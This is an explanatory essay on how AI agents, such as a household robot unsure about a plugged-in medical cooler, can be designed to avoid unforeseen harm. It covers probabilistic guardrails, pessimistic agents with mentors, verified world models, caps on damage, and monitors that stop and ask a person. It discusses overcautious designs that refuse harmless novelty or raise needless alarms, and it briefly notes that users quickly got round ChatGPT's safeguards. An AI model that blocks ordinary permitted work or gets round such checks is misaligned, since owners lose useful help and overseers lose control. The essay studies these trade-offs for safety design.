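One proposal is to train agents on far more varied data. A robot whose model was trained on much of the internet may not need to have seen this box before, because the model has learned that humming, plugged-in objects are usually doing a job and that people complain when somebody switches them off. The ARC-AGI-3 scores and Wayve's drives in unfamiliar cities are evidence that broad training can carry over to new situations.

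*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) replies to Lehman and colleagues with the theoretical argument that a language model gives some probability to every possible sequence of words, and therefore to every outcome that words can describe. On this view, an unforeseen event is a very rare one, or one covered by the probability left over for things that have not yet occurred.

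The argument is right about the list, but it doesn't help the robot much. The sentence "this box keeps medicine cold" has some probability, as do countless others about the box, and the robot has to pick out that one and judge how likely it is before reaching for the plug. If nothing similar occurs in the training data, training will not correct a model that assigns a probability of one in a million where one in a hundred would be reasonable. The same paper also rejects the idea that larger models will solve the problem, because uncertainty is inherent in ordinary language and open-ended environments. For instance, an owner who says "clear the counter" may or may not mean the things that are plugged in.

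A designer can also make better use of the hypotheses a system already has. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks any action whose chance of harm may be too high. The paper assumes that one of the system's theories is right, but the system doesn't know which. If the system averages the theories' estimates of harm, the wrong theories can outweigh the right one.

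| What the box is | Robot's probability | Chance that unplugging it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A radio | 90% | 0.1% |
| A battery charger | 9% | 2% |
| A medical cooler | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is about 1.2%, so a guardrail that used the average and allowed up to 5% would let the robot unplug the box. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail instead considers the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it, then uses the highest harm estimate among those it kept. If α is 0.05, it keeps the radio and the charger, and the highest estimate is 2%, so the robot may go ahead. If α is 0.005, it also keeps the cooler, and its 90% estimate blocks the action.

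They prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped, so the guardrail never understates the real chance of harm. This guarantee makes the robot cautious. If the true theory had a prior of 1% and the designer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005. The robot must then take into account theories with as little as about a two-thousandth of the total probability, and some theory of that kind will predict harm from almost any action.

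The guarantee also requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. If none of the robot's theories allows for medical coolers, the guardrail can approve unplugging the box even if its calculation is correct. Bengio and colleagues list deriving such bounds from partial theories as an open problem. Partial theories are closer to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong.

They tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Any payout above a threshold blew up the machine and ended the game, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near zero blocked almost everything, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α near one, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes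 slightly worse.

The permitted level of risk also mattered. An agent that accepts a 10% chance of an explosion on each of 25 pulls has about a 93% chance of at least one, and even a guardrail that knew the true payout rule did badly at that risk level. The agent's list included the true rule in every game, so the experiment does not show what happens when that rule is missing from the list.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

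Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that can avoid disasters its designers never described. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction β of its total belief. It then applies the maxmin rule to those models, choosing the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest. The agent hands the decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn clearly more than this plan would, or when even this plan's lowest expected reward is zero. The mentor is a person or trusted program that acts in the agent's place.

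The protection depends on the robot's list including a model that matches the real world exactly, except that all reward stops forever once the robot unplugs the box. The robot has never unplugged it, so none of its experience counts against this model. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set and unplugging the box has a worst case of zero reward. The robot will therefore clear around the box or call the mentor, even if it knows nothing about medicine or what the box is for.

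Cohen and Hutter prove that this works for any event that a program could recognise within computing limits the designer sets. If the event has never happened, the probability that the agent will ever be the one to cause it for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c is the probability of the model in which reward stops, relative to that of the true model. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, keeping the probability below 5% requires a β of 99.99995%. With β at 95%, the formula gives a number far above one, so it guarantees nothing. Practice under the mentor's control can raise the probability of the true model. If that probability reaches 50% before the robot starts acting on its own, a β of 99.9975% is enough.

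This agent comes closer than the others to handling outcomes that nobody has listed, but it has serious drawbacks. It cannot tell harmful from harmless novelty, so it may also refuse to try a better way of stacking plates until the mentor has done it. Its theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the owner once unplugs the empty cooler to clean behind it, the theorem no longer covers unplugging the cooler. It may still cover the narrower event of unplugging a full cooler, but a prior that favours simple models will give that event a smaller c, so β must be higher.

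The agent also depends heavily on its mentor. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. But Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and the theorem does not cover harm that the mentor does. Nobody can run the full agent, because the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The design shows what a cautious agent could achieve with unlimited computing power if the true model is on the list.

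### Proofs that cover a set of possibilities

A designer can also check the robot's plans before it carries them out. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe systems with three parts. A world model predicts what an action will do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. They argue that testing alone is not enough, and note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

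Dalrymple and colleagues include household robots among their examples. They suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person, because people are too complicated for a model that is both accurate and readable. The verifier approves a plan only if it is safe for every behaviour in the set. The robot's designer could treat the box the same way. The model might include both possibilities, that the box can lose power safely and that it cannot, without giving either a probability. The verifier would then reject any plan that involves unplugging the box.

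That deals with ambiguity, but a proof doesn't cover behaviour outside the set. If the model allows for the box losing power but not for it leaking when tilted, the verifier may approve a plan to tip the box on its side and slide it along the counter. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, that minimum is about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. The designer needs a sound estimate of ε, which is hardest to get in the unfamiliar situations where the model is most likely to fail.

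They make two further replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them where others can check them. This is an advantage, because an engineer who reads the model may notice that it leaves out leaks. The second is that an AI system able to carry out plans dangerous to humanity would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible by then. That may be true of a system that sets out to take control, but a robot can ruin medicine because its model is missing something.

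Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest effort to build such tools. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) sets out the programme's revised plan. The programme aims to build a modelling language that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and it still lists models with imprecise probabilities as a goal not yet met. It had planned to spend £18 million on adapting AI models to the work. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped this part because general models were improving so fast, and put more into the mathematical tools.

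ARIA is starting with cybersecurity, where there is a good precedent. In an earlier American programme, software components with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew. People can inspect a program's code in full, but they have no equally complete description of a physical environment such as a kitchen. Ammann lists robots in human environments only as a possible later application.

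*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes to narrow this gap with models that an agent learns from experience and a verifier can still analyse. The agent would measure how far events depart from the specification and correct its behaviour while acting. This might let the robot add leaks to its model after seeing one, but it would still not anticipate the first one. The paper cites early results for several parts of the design, but the complete design remains a proposal.

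### Capping what an action can cost

A limit on exposure requires less knowledge of the box. The designer restricts how much damage an action can do, as Gen Re's imaginary insurer did when it used a sub-limit to cap its losses from an attack it could not predict. For example, the designer might require the robot to restore any power supply within ten minutes of interrupting it, which would save the medicine even though neither the robot nor the designer knew it was there.

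Limits on hardware can be easier to verify than a general ban on harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computer hardware that works only in one place or for a fixed time, or that an operator can slow down or switch off remotely. Proving that a chip stops after an hour does not require a definition of harm or a model of the system's surroundings.

Limits need to apply to totals as well as to single actions. A robot that may spend up to £20 on each purchase can still spend £2,000 in a hundred purchases. Limits must also apply to all copies of a system combined. If 100,000 robots receive the same faulty update and each can do £100 of damage, the maker faces a possible loss of £10 million in one day. Releasing the update to 1,000 robots first initially limits the possible loss to £100,000.

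Preferring reversible actions works similarly. Sliding the box along the counter is easy to undo, but throwing it away may not be. The designer can score each plan by how much harder it makes restoring the kitchen to the state it would have been in if the robot had done nothing. Ammann makes a similar comparison for safety, limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. But judging what is reversible also requires knowledge. Ten minutes without power is harmless if the box is a cooler but could kill someone if it is a breathing machine.

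Reserves give an agent more ways to recover from a surprise. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that carries more fuel than it needs to reach its destination. The extra weight makes every flight slightly less efficient, but in an emergency the fuel lets the pilot wait or divert. A robot could keep a fifth of its battery unused so that it can always put down what it is holding and return to its dock. An optimiser trained only on ordinary days would tend to remove this margin, because it has no benefit on those days.

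All these measures have drawbacks on ordinary days. The ten-minute rule also stops the robot from unplugging the toaster and putting it away, so the owner will have to do that or grant an exception.

The comparison with insurance fails because an insurer's customer has agreed to bear any loss above the policy limit, while the relative whose medicine spoils has made no such agreement. A contract can limit the compensation that the robot's maker owes without limiting the illness that follows. Physical limits reduce some kinds of harm directly, since a weak arm cannot throw a heavy pan. They offer less protection against harm that comes through a chain of events, since pulling out a plug takes little force. For harm to third parties, then, a designer usually has no equivalent of the insurer's known maximum loss, and heavy tails are again a problem.

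### Stopping and asking a person

A robot that detects that its model does not fit can stop and ask for help. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar design for driverless cars, in which a monitor checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold and a backup system takes over if they do not. The backup has a narrower task and relies on weaker assumptions. For the household robot, the backup task might be to put down what it is carrying, move away from the counter and send the owner a photograph of the box.

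Detecting the mismatch is the hard part. Valdenegro-Toro notes that open-set recognition covers unknown unknowns only partly, because there may be infinitely many unknown classes, which nobody can list. A system may also fail to detect that it lacks knowledge. For example, the robot might classify the box as a radio with high confidence and never raise an alarm.

Looking for disagreement among several models helps only if they do not all make the same mistake. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) put 36 questions meant to involve Knightian uncertainty to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only six questions led all four models to answer that the matter could not be determined. On five others, all four gave the same definite answer. The paper took this as a sign of a shared assumption and replaced those questions. These are not the latest models, but the result shows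 why agreement is weak evidence that a system is dealing with a familiar kind of case.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose the robot handles 200 objects a day, wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and meets one truly unfamiliar object a month. It will ask roughly 300 needless questions for each useful one. An owner who answers ten questions a day will probably start approving them without looking. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% leaves about one needless question a day, but usually makes the monitor miss more of the unfamiliar objects. It is better for the robot to ask only when an object is unfamiliar and the planned action would be hard to undo. It would then ask before unplugging the box but not before wiping around it.

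The person may not know the answer either, since a babysitter who gets the photograph has no more idea than the robot what the box does. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) reviews evidence that people also reason badly under uncertainty, for example by looking for information that confirms what they already think. Pilditch adds that errors on hard problems are difficult to detect, so people may come to trust a tool too much and lose practice at judging for themselves. AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people, so better general judgement is no longer a reason to ask the owner. The owner is still worth asking because they can phone the relative and have the authority to decide what happens in the house.

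It also matters whether the robot asks a person to act or to approve a plan. Cohen and Hutter's mentor takes the action, but most owners would only give approval. Cohen and Hutter warn that someone who would never stumble into a disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. An owner who would never unplug the cooler might approve "store small appliances" without thinking of the cooler.

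Stopping is safe only if the agent can stop somewhere safe. The robot can leave the box alone with little harm, but it cannot freeze while helping someone out of the bath. Suppose its monitor raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 baths, and one sudden stop in ten causes a fall. False alarms then cause one fall in every 10,000 baths, which may be more than unfamiliar situations would have caused without the monitor. The backup task must therefore be to finish lowering the person onto a seat, and designers must test that manoeuvre as carefully as the main one. Waymo's cars had the same problem at junctions where the traffic lights were out. They blocked the road while waiting for an answer, and too many sent requests at once.

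### Keeping many policies and removing the weak ones

Lehman and colleagues think the other designs still depend too much on what people can anticipate. They propose "diversify-and-filter", a strategy modelled on biological evolution. Developers would train many policies that do the ordinary job in different ways, then remove those that fail when something unusual happens.

For the robot, one policy might lift everything off the counter, another might wipe around objects, and a third might leave alone anything plugged in. All three could score equally well in ordinary kitchens. Developers would then test them in rare situations written by people or a language model. A simulated kitchen with a fish tank on the counter would rule out the policy that lifts everything. The policy that leaves plugged-in objects alone would pass, and it would later protect the medicine in the cooler, even though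 no simulation had included a cooler.

Hamidi and Deacon (2026) support the proposal in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, arguing that optimisation deals well with known unknowns but that unknown ones require a search for novelty. A policy in such a search only has to meet a minimum standard of survival, not beat every other policy, so unusual approaches are not lost early. They point to the immune system, which produces cells with partly random receptors and multiplies those that recognise an invader. This lets it respond to substances that neither the animal nor its ancestors have encountered.

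The evidence comes mostly from biology, and Lehman and colleagues say they know of no work that has used open-ended search to tackle Knightian uncertainty directly. They concede that training on imagined scenarios is still a form of anticipation. Their proposal therefore depends on policies that survived past surprises being more likely to survive future ones. That assumption is plausible for a general habit such as leaving plugged-in objects alone, but past survival is a weak measure of reliability. By the rule of three, surviving 100 independent tests shows only that the failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below 3%.

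The main objection is that evolution relies on deaths to remove what fails. The immune system can discard cells, but a manufacturer cannot put 20 policies into homes and withdraw whichever one kills somebody. Diversity can also make the worst outcome more likely. Suppose each of 20 policies has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that appears in the same year. If each policy runs a twentieth of the robots, a flaw in one affects only 5% of homes, whereas a flaw in a single shared policy could affect all of them. But if one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe for everyone, the chance of that catastrophe rises from 1% with a single policy to about 18% with 20.

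The filtering therefore has to take place where failures do little harm, such as in simulation or on tasks whose effects are easy to undo. Lehman and colleagues suggest feeding training data to competing language models in the order people produced it, and keeping the models that cope best with each new period. This would expose the models to real surprises that their developers did not invent, without putting anyone at risk. However, the historical record contains few examples of the largest disasters, and none of kinds that have not yet happened.
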